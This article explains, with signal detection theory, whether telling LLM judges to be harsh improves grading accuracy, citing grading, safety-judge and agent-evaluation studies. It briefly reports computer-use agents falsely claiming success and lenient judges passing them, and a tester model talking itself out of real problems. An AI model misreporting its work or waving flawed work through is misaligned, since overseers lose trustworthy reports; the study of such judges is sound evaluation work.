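# Does prompting models to be harsh or contrarian make their judgments more accurate?

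## What harsh prompting is and how accuracy is measured

Harsh prompting means telling a language model to be severe, or to take the opposing side, when it assesses a piece of work. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text in reply to instructions (the prompt). People now use these programs as judge models to mark exams, review papers, check computer code and grade the output of other models. Users often suspect that a judge model is too lenient, so they tell it to grade strictly, be a brutal critic or play devil's advocate, hoping to make it more accurate. The harsher judge might get better at telling good work from bad, or it might just reject more of both.

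Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models mark 570 students' answers to a practical university exam in computer vision, in which students write programs that interpret images. Two human graders had already marked every submission independently, out of 35, and the researchers treated the average of their two marks as correct. The neutral prompt began "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The harsh prompt began "You are a HARSH teaching assistant", then told the models to give the minimum defensible score for any task that was incomplete, buggy or at odds with the marking scheme. It ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The rest of the prompt, including the reference solution and the marking scheme, was the same in both versions.

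Under the neutral prompt, Mistral-Small-24B, a mid-sized downloadable model, differed from the human average by 3.66 marks per student, which is respectable given that the two humans differed by 2.61. Under the harsh prompt it gave almost every student zero, and its average mark rounded to 0.00 out of 35. Another downloadable model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, kept marking under the harsh prompt, but inconsistently. It gave 0 to one answer that both humans had marked 12 out of 12, even though in its written comments it had awarded ten points for the parts of that answer.

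These bad cases were not isolated. The harsh prompt pushed 14 of 17 downloadable models to an error at least three times the gap between the two human graders. Commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also marked further from the humans under it, but they kept grading. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same three-sentence prompt made seven of the 17 downloadable models more accurate. To explain how one prompt can make one model grade much worse on one exam and help another model on a different exam, we need to separate what the prompt asks for from what "accurate" means.

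### Four instructions that go by one name

An instruction to "be harsh" can be only a request about tone, which leaves the model to work out what severity involves. The exam prompt opens with such a request, followed by two rules. When Habibullah and colleagues kept the opening but removed both rules, Mistral-Small-24B's error was 5.62 marks, somewhat worse than with the neutral prompt. Restoring the ban on partial credit raised the error to 26.04. When they kept both rules but changed "HARSH" to "FAIR", the error was still 25.05, so the word itself had rather little effect.

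The damage came from a stricter standard, meaning a change in what work must achieve to pass. Judge models seem to respond readily to this kind of instruction. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) shows this more cleanly, using four models that label material as safe or unsafe. It found that replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and that over 99% of the flips went from unsafe to safe. But changing the standard may also change the right answer. If a teacher wants code that fails to run to earn nothing, then a zero is correct and the human marks are the wrong answer key. Asking whether a stricter standard improved accuracy makes sense only if the answer key stays fixed while the prompt changes.

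An order to search for faults tells the judge what to do before reaching a verdict, such as checking each step, listing every error, or assuming that something is wrong and finding it. In principle, such an order can give the judge new evidence, which neither a tone nor a standard does directly. Prompt writers rarely use it alone. The strict judge in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which scores Korean essays from 1 to 5, is told to "Assume that essay_text has flaws" and to give high scores only on clear evidence to the contrary. The prompt also caps a criterion at 3 when the judge finds no specific evidence of merit. The presumption of flaws invites a search, while the cap is a standard, so if that judge gives lower scores than a neutral one, nobody can tell from the scores alone which instruction was responsible.

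The remaining kind is the contrarian instruction, which tells a model to argue against a claim, a plan or a person regardless of its own assessment. A person or model that follows such an instruction is playing devil's advocate. The result is an argument rather than a verdict. A model that obeys perfectly will object to a sound proof as readily as to a broken one, so its objecting doesn't show whether the proof is sound. Any gain in accuracy has to come afterwards, when a person, another model or the same model judges whether the objections hold up.

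Asking a model to be harsh is different from being rude *to* it, although discussions often mix the two up. In the much-cited paper *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT-4o in five tones. It got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude, with openings such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and 80.8% when they were very polite. The model wasn't judging anyone's work, and the insults didn't give it a standard to apply or faults to look for.

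The result has also held up poorly in later work. A larger follow-up, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), ran the same 50 questions ten times per tone, and ChatGPT-4o scored 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones. On a further 570 questions, threats lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT-5-nano from 82.4% to 71.2% and raised that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89.4% to 90.7%. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones in 36 combinations of model and task, and the rude prompt did worse in 27 of them, usually by a small margin. In any case, the effect of rudeness is weak evidence about the effect of telling a model to mark strictly.

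### Flaws as signals, rejections as alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating what a judge can perceive from how readily it acts on what it perceives. It developed in research on perception, where psychologists measuring how well people could hear a faint tone had to account for listeners who said yes to nearly everything. The theory applies to judging work as it does to lie detection, medical diagnosis, factory inspection and jury trials, which are among the many later uses listed in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999).

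Suppose that every item is either flawed or sound, and that the judge must reject it or accept it. The flaw is the signal, and rejecting is the judge's way of saying "yes, there is one". Two numbers then describe the judge's performance completely:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of flawed items that the judge rejects. The flawed items that it lets through are false acceptances, or misses.
- FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of sound items that the judge rejects. These are false rejections.

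The theory also models how the two numbers arise. The judge forms an overall impression of how wrong each item looks, which can be placed on a line from "looks fine" to "looks terrible". Flawed items look worse on average, but the impressions are noisy. For example, some sound answers look suspicious because they use an odd method, and some wrong answers are well written. So the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound items and, further along the line, one for flawed items. The judge rejects any item whose impression falls beyond a cut-off on the line.

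If the judge moves the cut-off towards "looks fine", it will catch more flawed items but also reject more sound ones, because the curves overlap. It can raise H and lower FA together only by reducing the overlap, which means getting better at telling flawed items from sound ones.

The distance between the two peaks is the judge's discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the cut-off is its criterion, written c. Both follow from the two observed rates:

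d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a proportion p of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas for d′ and c follow from where the cut-off lies relative to the two peaks. If a judge rejects 16% of sound items, its cut-off is one standard deviation above the peak for sound items, a distance of −z(FA). If it also rejects 84% of flawed items, the cut-off is one standard deviation below the peak for flawed items, a distance of z(H). The two distances add up to d′, the gap between the peaks, which here is 2. The criterion c is the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the peaks, which here is 0.

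A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell flawed items from sound ones at all. The criterion, c, is 0 when the judge favours neither verdict, positive when it needs a lot of evidence of a flaw before it rejects, and negative when it rejects readily. A lenient judge has a c so high that most of its errors are acceptances of flawed items.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same two formulas to models that refuse dangerous requests, counting refusal as the "yes", and finds that prompts mainly change c. The meaning of c's sign varies between papers because some researchers count acceptance as the "yes", and a low c then means that the judge accepts readily.

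A harsh instruction could lower c, raise d′, or do both. It could also lower d′ if it distracts the judge from the work. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which different instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. A language model may not behave like a jury, but this research shows that an instruction can change many verdicts without making anyone more perceptive.

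### One judge at three thresholds

Suppose a judge model has a d′ of 1.5, which is decent but far from perfect. It starts out lenient, with c at 0.75, and increasingly harsh prompts lower c to 0 and then to −0.75 without changing d′. The table gives its rejection rates at each setting, and its accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right) on two batches of 100 answers.

| Criterion | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (FA) | Accuracy, 30 wrong in 100 | Accuracy, 70 wrong in 100 |
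|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.75 (lenient) | 50% | 7% | 80% | 63% |
| c = 0 (neutral) | 77% | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| c = −0.75 (harsh) | 93% | 50% | 63% | 80% |

The fourth column is calculated as follows. In the batch with 30 wrong answers, the lenient judge rejects 15 of the 30 and accepts about 65 of the 70 right ones, so it gets 80 verdicts right. The harsh judge rejects 28 of the 30 wrong answers but also half of the 70 right ones, so it gets 63 verdicts right. At the same rates, in the batch with 70 wrong answers, the lenient judge misses 35 of them, while the harsh judge rejects 65 of them and only 15 right ones.

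So a researcher who tried harsh prompts on the first batch would report that they lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, and a researcher who tried them on the second would report that they raised it by 17. Both would be correct, even though the prompts didn't change the judge's ability to tell right from wrong. The results differ only because the two batches have different base rates (the share of judged items that are flawed).

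The gain on the second batch is still real, because someone sorting mostly wrong answers is better off with the harsh judge. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. But the gain comes from moving the threshold, so it turns into a loss on a batch of mostly correct answers. The user could have had the same gain by asking for a score and choosing a different threshold.

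The effect of a harsh prompt depends as much on how generous the model already is as on the work being graded, and this largely explains the different results on the two exams. Habibullah and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 downloadable models marked too high on the machine learning exam under the neutral prompt. The more generous a model had been, the more the harsh prompt tended to help it (a correlation of −0.73 between the neutral bias and the change in error). On the computer vision exam, the models had not been especially generous, so there was little to correct, and the harsh prompt helped none of the 17.

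Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every answer a zero, which puts it near the far end of the same line. A judge that rejects everything has an H and an FA of 100%, so its verdicts don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Mistral's marks therefore reflected almost nothing of what it could detect about the answers.

### What a fair test has to report

Raw accuracy, then, cannot settle whether harshness helps a model to judge. Accuracy can also barely change when a model's judgments have shifted. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible-sounding explanation attached. With the explanations, overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. The models accepted more right answers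 as well as more wrong ones, and the gains offset most of the losses. Their average d′, which measures how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change. The explanations made the models more lenient, but a harsh prompt could have the opposite effect, making them reject more right and wrong answers with little change in accuracy.

The same caution applies to two other sets of results. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for a judge model and found accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%. But on the items where the designs almost all agreed, some judges made only false-positive errors and others made only false-negative ones. Longer and more detailed prompts also made judges stricter, even without instructions to be harsh. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave their best small judge models six different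 personas, including "strict" and "lenient", and accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. That figure doesn't show whether the judges ignored the personas or traded one kind of error for the other in roughly equal numbers.

The simplest fix is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items that the judge accepts and the share of bad items that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50% on average, and the mix of good and bad items in the test doesn't affect a judge's expected score. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a rule. The first judge caught 63 of the 83 and the second only 47, but the second raised fewer false alarms, so its plain accuracy was higher, 90% to 85%. The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that approved all 1,000 responses without reading them would have a plain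 accuracy of almost 92%, higher than either, but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the judge's threshold. The imaginary judge above has a balanced accuracy of 72% when lenient, 77% at the midpoint and 72% again when harsh, all with the same d′. If a harsh prompt improves balanced accuracy, it may therefore only have corrected a threshold that was too lenient. That correction can be well worth having, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling the two classes apart.

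Even d′ can mislead when it is calculated from a single pair of rates, because the formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Suppose the curve for flawed answers is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for sound ones, because some errors are glaring and others subtle. A judge with an H of 50% and an FA of 7% has a measured d′ of 1.5. If it lowers its cut-off until it rejects half the sound answers, H rises to 84% and the measured d′ falls to 1.0, even though its ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones hasn't changed.

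*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two groups had the same ability but different thresholds. Standard measures, including d′, showed a difference in ability far too often. A related measure, d_a, mostly avoided this error. It allows for curves of different widths, but that requires more than one point per judge.

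If a judge rates its suspicion of each item from 1 to 6, a researcher can set the threshold in any of five places and get five pairs of hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) from one run. Plotting H against FA traces an ROC curve. The points for a harsh prompt land on the neutral prompt's curve if the harsh instruction only moves the threshold, and above it if the instruction improves the judge's discrimination.

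A fair test of a harsh instruction would run the same model on the same good and bad items, with and without the instruction, and score its judgments against an answer key that does not depend on the prompt. It would report the base rate and the separate rejection rates for good and bad items, along with d′ and c or, better, ratings. It would also include the full prompts and change only one of the four kinds of instruction at a time.

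The items must also be hard enough to produce some false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that when people watching for rare events raise almost no false alarms, researchers cannot distinguish a more cautious observer from a less perceptive one. The same problem arises with a judge that rejects nearly everything. At rates of exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite and d′ is undefined until the researcher applies a correction, commonly adding half a case to each count of rejections and one to each total.

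Confidence needs a measure of its own. Calibration is the match between how sure a judge says it is and how often it is right: of the verdicts that it gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be correct. A judge can separate good work from bad quite well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it is right 77% of the time and always says 95%. A harsh prompt might deflate that confidence without altering a single verdict. (Habibullah and colleagues use "calibration" for something else, the fit between a model's general level of marks and the human level, which is closer to the criterion.)

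### Three views of what harshness does

One view is that language models are too lenient by default, and that a harsh instruction corrects this by moving their threshold for accepting work closer to where it should be. A second view is that harshness only moves the threshold, so the judge rejects more good work along with the bad and gets no better at telling them apart. A third view, from research on human groups, is that assigned opposition is less effective than authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who really holds the opposing view. On this view, a model told to disagree will raise objections without much of the benefit of real disagreement.

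## The view that harshness corrects a lenient default

If a judge model accepts nearly everything, most of its errors are likely to be false acceptances, so pushing it towards rejection should remove more errors than it adds. This is the best argument for harsh prompting. The prompt only has to make the judge act on flaws it already partly detects, not make it better at detecting them.

Judge models seem to detect some of the flaws they let through. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described a system in which one copy of its model Claude built web applications and another tested them. In early runs, the tester would find real problems, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. The engineer found it far easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. But this took several rounds of reading the tester's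 logs, finding verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting the prompt. The engineer was in effect tuning the tester to match their own judgments, which most people don't do when they tell a model to "be harsh".

### How much judge models let through

The term "agreeableness bias" comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025; the Korean essay study mentioned earlier is a different paper with the same title). In this study, 14 language models wrote feedback on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models to provide an answer key. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Of the invalid feedback, 26% was missed by all 14 judges.

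A judge that rejects 25% of invalid items and 4% of valid ones has a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 1.2, which is very lenient. The least lenient judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and 16.2% of the valid. Its d′ is also about 1.1, but its criterion is only 0.45. It caught twice as much bad feedback as a typical judge but was no better at telling bad from good. A harsh prompt might produce the same kind of change. Jain and colleagues got a milder version by pooling votes. When they rejected every item that at least four of the 14 judges objected to, they caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

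Those judges date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same tendency. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing on a computer or phone. The judges saw records of 1,019 attempts, 57% of which had failed, and decided whether each had done what the user asked. Three people independently labelled every attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

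False acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one across all the judges, and about two to one among the strongest. The most common mistake was passing an unfinished task, which made up two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. Of the 27 judges, 23 were more accurate on successful attempts than on failed ones. The most extreme was the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B, which accepted 99.8% of the successes but rejected only 46.3% of the failures.

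Judges seem to be lenient because they rely on the agent's own account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the written record of the agent's thoughts and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, whereas changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%. A judge can therefore accept an agent's false claim of success. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling judges to verify completion, but they did not test this. Such an instruction, which directs the judge to look for a particular fault, might work better than a general instruction to be harsh.

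Plausible explanations made the judges tested by Cai and colleagues more lenient, and sometimes reversed even confident rejections. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" on its own, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time after seeing it with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing it with empty filler in place of the explanation.

Models are lenient in other tasks too, including reviewing research papers. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), five models judging chart edits caught between 28% and 70% of the bad edits when they were given no examples. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the rate from 64.0% to 84.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 69.6% to 82.5% for GPT-5.2, but made little difference for the three weaker judges.

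Some of this leniency may come from the prompt rather than the model. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge of answers about videos a set of example verdicts and varied the share that were acceptances. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human consensus. When most were rejections, it stayed within 1.5 points of the human consensus. The worked example in Jain and colleagues' prompt labels a piece of feedback "valid", which may have contributed to the agreeableness they measured. Where the examples cause the leniency, rebalancing them would be a more direct fix than adding a harsh instruction.

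### Three lines added to a prompt

The evidence so far shows that many judges are lenient, but not that harsh instructions help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Michael Overton of the University of Idaho describes a small test that is closer to how people ordinarily use harsh prompts. Four models classified 400 texts as positive, neutral or negative. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then rated the four models' explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as fluency, coherence and factuality.

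The first prompt produced very generous scores, although it already said that evaluations "should be very critical". Overton then added three passages, which told the judge to act as an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", reminded it to respond as a harsh critic, and told it to check that its final response was harsh but fair. Of the 36 average scores (four models on nine criteria), 33 fell and the other three stayed at 5.00. The scores also spread out more. According to an editor's note on the article, the harsher judge drew sharper distinctions between good and mediocre work.

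The data don't establish that conclusion. A wider spread would be useful if the judge had been giving a 5 to both good and mediocre explanations and now separated them. But scores also spread out when a judge becomes more erratic. Random ratings, for example, would be widely spread but unrelated to quality. The article's statistical tests show that the two sets of scores differ, which would be true in either case. Telling the two cases apart would require checking whether the new low scores went to the worse explanations, using an answer key such as expert ratings or explanations with planted faults.

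One reason for caution is that the harsh prompt led to a lower score for GPT-OSS, which Overton described as high-performing, than for Gemma 3, which Overton included as a deliberately weak model for comparison. Averaged over the nine criteria, GPT-OSS fell from 4.55 under the first prompt to 4.30 under the harsh one, while Gemma fell from 4.52 to 4.34. More than half of GPT-OSS's fall came from coherence, where its score dropped from 4.86 to 3.63. The scores don't show whether GPT-OSS classified texts well but explained itself badly, which the harsh prompt exposed, or whether the judge overreacted, as Overton suspected.

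Cai and colleagues tried something similar with an answer key. They showed ten judges persuasive explanations and told them to decide conservatively. On average, this instruction increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to the explanations alone. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B. The judges also accepted 11% more right answers than they had with no explanation. But the explanations alone had already made them more likely to accept answers, so that comparison doesn't show how many right answers the instruction led them to reject.

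### Where the best threshold lies

Signal detection theory also makes it possible to calculate how far a harsh prompt should lower a lenient judge's threshold.

Suppose a judge lowers its cut-off slightly. It now rejects a few items that it used to accept, all of which look about equally suspicious. Accuracy rises if most of them are flawed and falls if most are sound. So the best cut-off is the level of suspicion at which an item is as likely to be flawed as sound.

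At the cut-off c, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, the bell curve for flawed items is e^(c × d′) times as high as the curve for sound items. This comes from dividing the formula for one bell curve by the formula for the other, when both have a width of 1 and their peaks are d′ apart. Weighting each curve by how common that kind of item is, the two are equally likely when

share bad × e^(c × d′) = share good

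Taking logarithms gives the best criterion, c*:

c* = ln(share good / share bad) / d′

If half the items are flawed, c* is 0. If most are good, c* is positive, so a judge *should* be somewhat lenient. If most are flawed, it should be somewhat harsh. The better the judge is at telling good items from flawed ones, the closer c* is to 0, because the judge has less need to rely on the base rate.

This version treats all errors as equally bad. When they aren't, each share is multiplied by the cost of getting that kind of item wrong:

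c* = ln[(share good × cost of a false rejection) / (share bad × cost of a false acceptance)] / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives an equivalent formula that also covers rewards for correct decisions. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the effects of the base rate and of the relative harm from each type of error add together. If good items are three times as common as bad ones but a miss does three times as much harm as a false rejection, the two effects cancel out and c* is 0.

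Anyone who has an answer key and has run both prompts can do a simpler check by looking at the items that the neutral prompt accepted and the harsh prompt rejected. Assuming no verdicts changed the other way, and that accepting a flawed item is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the harsh prompt helped if more than half of these items are flawed. If accepting a flawed item is k times as bad, the harsh prompt helped if more than 1/(k + 1) of them are flawed, which is a fifth when k = 4.

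### The same push on two judges

The same shift can help one model and hurt another, as two of the judges tested by Sun and colleagues show. Kimi-K2.5 rejected 79.2% of the failed attempts and 4.5% of the successful ones, which gives a d′ of 2.51 and a criterion of 0.44. Because 43% of the attempts succeeded and 57% failed, its best criterion is ln(0.43/0.57) / 2.51, or −0.11, so Kimi-K2.5 is too lenient by 0.55.

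Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 87.2% of the failures and 19.1% of the successes. Its d′ is 2.01 and its criterion is −0.13, almost exactly the best value of −0.14. The table shows what would happen if a harsh prompt lowered both judges' criteria by 0.55 and left d′ unchanged. The "after" rows are calculations from the theory, since nobody gave these judges such a prompt.

| Judge | Criterion | Failures rejected | Successes rejected | Accuracy |
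|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, before | 0.44 | 79% | 5% | 86% |
| Kimi-K2.5, after | −0.11 | 91% | 13% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, before | −0.13 | 87% | 19% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, after | −0.68 | 95% | 37% | 81% |

Kimi would gain about 3.5 percentage points, enough to match Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge in the study, which scored 89.7%. Haiku would lose about three points, because it had no leniency to correct and would now reject more than a third of the successful attempts.

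But if a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection, Haiku's best criterion is ln[0.43 / (0.57 × 3)] / 2.01, or −0.69, almost exactly where the harsh prompt would put it. That weighting could be reasonable if the verdicts are used to train agents, since passing failed attempts would reward agents for claiming success. The harsh prompt, which overshoots when both errors are equally bad, would then be about right, even though it still lowers accuracy. Whether a judge is too lenient therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of error is.

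The programming feedback is a more extreme case. Only about 7.5% of it was invalid, so for a judge with a d′ of 1.1, the criterion that maximises accuracy is about 2.3. The typical judge's criterion was 1.2, which was already stricter than that. It got about 91% of its verdicts right, compared with 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything and about 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most invalid feedback. Harsher judging would therefore have reduced raw accuracy in the best-known demonstration of leniency.

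But raw accuracy again makes a judge that accepts everything look better than it is. By the same arithmetic, Gemini's threshold is better than the typical judge's if passing bad feedback does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting good feedback. That may well be true for a beginner who can't tell when a correction is wrong. The case for harshness on this task depends on a judgment about how harmful each error is.

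### Judges that are already strict

The argument also assumes that the judge is too lenient by default, and some are not. Of the 27 judges of computer-use agents, four judged failures more accurately than successes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate on successes, accepting 97.5% of them and catching 80.3% of the failures. Models that check code also sometimes reject correct programs.

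The model can matter more than the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that a detailed prompt lowered the share of errors that were false acceptances by 29 percentage points, while switching models changed it by up to 56. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash made only false acceptances on the nearly unanimous items, while GPT-5.5 made only false rejections. A harsh prompt might help Gemini, but it would push GPT-5.5 further toward false rejections.

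The clearest evidence that models are not always lenient by default comes from essay marking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models gave essays lower marks than humans did and penalised minor errors that humans tended to overlook. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The average marks of the harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points, although all 12 ranked the essays about equally close to the way humans did. Moving to a newer version of a model shifted its average mark by as much as 133 points, so a harsh instruction that corrects leniency in one version could make the next version too harsh.

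On other tasks, the lenient bias is too small to need a strong correction. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges' grades with those of native-speaking experts on answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Four judges were lenient, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.4 was strict by 1.1 points.

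Judges may also respond more strongly to pressure to reject than to pressure to accept. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges of AI agents a cue that the agent had done badly or well, and measured how often each cue turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The negative cue did so more often on four of five datasets. On one set of database tasks, it overturned 61% of the correct verdicts it opposed, while the positive cue overturned 34%. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which most attempts had passed, where the negative cue overturned 21% and the positive cue 36%. A negative cue differs from an instruction to be strict, but many harsh prompts contain one, such as "assume that this has flaws".

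Instead of guessing the judge's bias, a user can measure it on a sample of essays that humans have already marked. In Sunkavalli's study, 30 to 100 marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that this kind of correction could fix. For the judge that did worst at a pass mark, adjusting the scores cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. The adjustment can raise or lower scores, and it doesn't require the model to interpret the word "harsh".

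## The view that harshness only moves the threshold

A judge model told to "be a brutal critic" gets the same instruction before a sound proof as before a broken one, so the instruction can't help it work out which is which. On this view, harshness therefore makes a judge reject more work without making it better at telling good work from bad.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a harsh instruction carries no information about the item being judged. The second is that a judge can only trade one kind of error for the other unless it gets new information or makes better use of what it has. Both premises hold up fairly well, but a well-written prompt might help the judge make better use of the information it already has.

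### Why the same words cannot sort the items

Suppose that a judge weighs evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. Let x be how bad an item looks to it, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. As in the calculation of the best threshold, the odds that the item is flawed are

odds = (share bad / share good) × e^(x × d′)

The judge rejects the item if these odds are high enough.

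A harsh instruction could affect this calculation in two places. The judge might treat it as evidence that most of the items are bad, which raises the first factor. Or it might give more weight to the harm of false acceptances, and so reject at lower odds. Either change lowers the cut-off on x equally for every item, but leaves x itself the same, because x comes from the item. If essay A looks worse than essay B under the neutral prompt, it still looks worse under the harsh one, so the judge can't fail B without also failing A.

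This view can be tested without an answer key. If harshness only lowers the threshold for rejection, nothing that the neutral prompt rejected should pass under the harsh one. Models vary from run to run, so a few items will switch from rejected to passed anyway, and running the neutral prompt twice gives a baseline for how many. If many more switched under the harsh prompt, that would mean it had reordered the items, which could make the judgments more or less accurate.

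The argument applies to the demand for severity itself, but some instructions that accompany it add information. A marking rule such as "code that doesn't run earns nothing" specifies what counts as a flaw, which helps if the judge had misunderstood the standard. A devil's advocate's objections are about the particular item, so they may also give the reader new information.

### How an instruction could still raise d′

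The premise about trading errors is a theorem for a judge that already makes the best possible use of its evidence. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, at any given rate of false alarms, no decision rule catches more signals than one that sets a cut-off on the ratio of the two curves. Telling such a judge to be harsh can therefore help only by moving it to a better threshold.

Real judges fall short of this, and they can improve by changing what they attend to. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) presented ten confessions by prison inmates to 61 students and 57 police investigators in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*. In five, the inmate described the crime he was in prison for, and in the other five, he made up a confession to somebody else's crime. Some participants watched the confessions on video and others only heard the sound.

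The listeners believed 70% of the true confessions and 51% of the false ones, while the viewers believed 57% and 62%. The listeners made fewer errors of both kinds even though they had less information, and their overall tendency to believe confessions was about the same. The viewers probably did worse because people read too much into visual cues, such as a suspect looking away, which don't reliably indicate lying. Kassin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people watching video detected lies better when told to concentrate on the speaker's words and voice.

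That last instruction improves discrimination even though it contains no information about any particular speaker. So the conclusion does not follow from the premise that an instruction carries no information about the item. Similarly, if a judge of computer-use agents relies too much on the agent's own account, an instruction to ignore that account and look at the screenshots might improve its discrimination.

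Checking for longer could help too. If a judge takes n independent looks at an item and averages its impressions, the two curves get narrower while their peaks stay in place, and d′ grows by a factor of √n. Two looks would raise a d′ of 1.5 to 2.1, and balanced accuracy at the best threshold from 77% to 86%. The looks have to be independent, because a model that overlooks the same error twice gains nothing from the second look.

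A harsh prompt could therefore raise d′ if it led a model to check more steps or discount a misleading cue. But "be harsh" is not an instruction to do either, and whether models do so anyway is an empirical question.

### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured discriminability and criterion separately while varying only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority. One "refuse" prompt was "Prioritize preventing harm over completing the task." One "answer" prompt was "Focus on giving a useful answer without unnecessary hesitation." Other priorities included asking about unclear requests and offering safe alternatives.

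Each family had three levels of clarity. The vague prompts only named the priority, the explicit ones specified when it applied, and the most detailed ones added instructions for doubtful cases. With three wordings at each level, there were 72 prompts in all. Ten downloadable models responded to 850 requests, of which 600 were unsafe. Three commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) responded to only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost.

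The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused. Partial η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in a measure that one factor accounts for after the other factors' contributions are removed. For prompt family, it was 0.286 for the criterion but only 0.080 for d′. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts, where the average criterion was 0.30, than under the "answer" prompts, where it was 0.55.

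That is a modest shift. At the study's typical d′ of about 2.4, it would raise refusals of unsafe requests from roughly 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

Clearer prompts had the same kind of effect. The average criterion fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with the most detailed ones, while d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). This is perhaps the more surprising result, because an explicit prompt specifies what to look for, so one might expect it to help the model sort the requests as well as make it more cautious.

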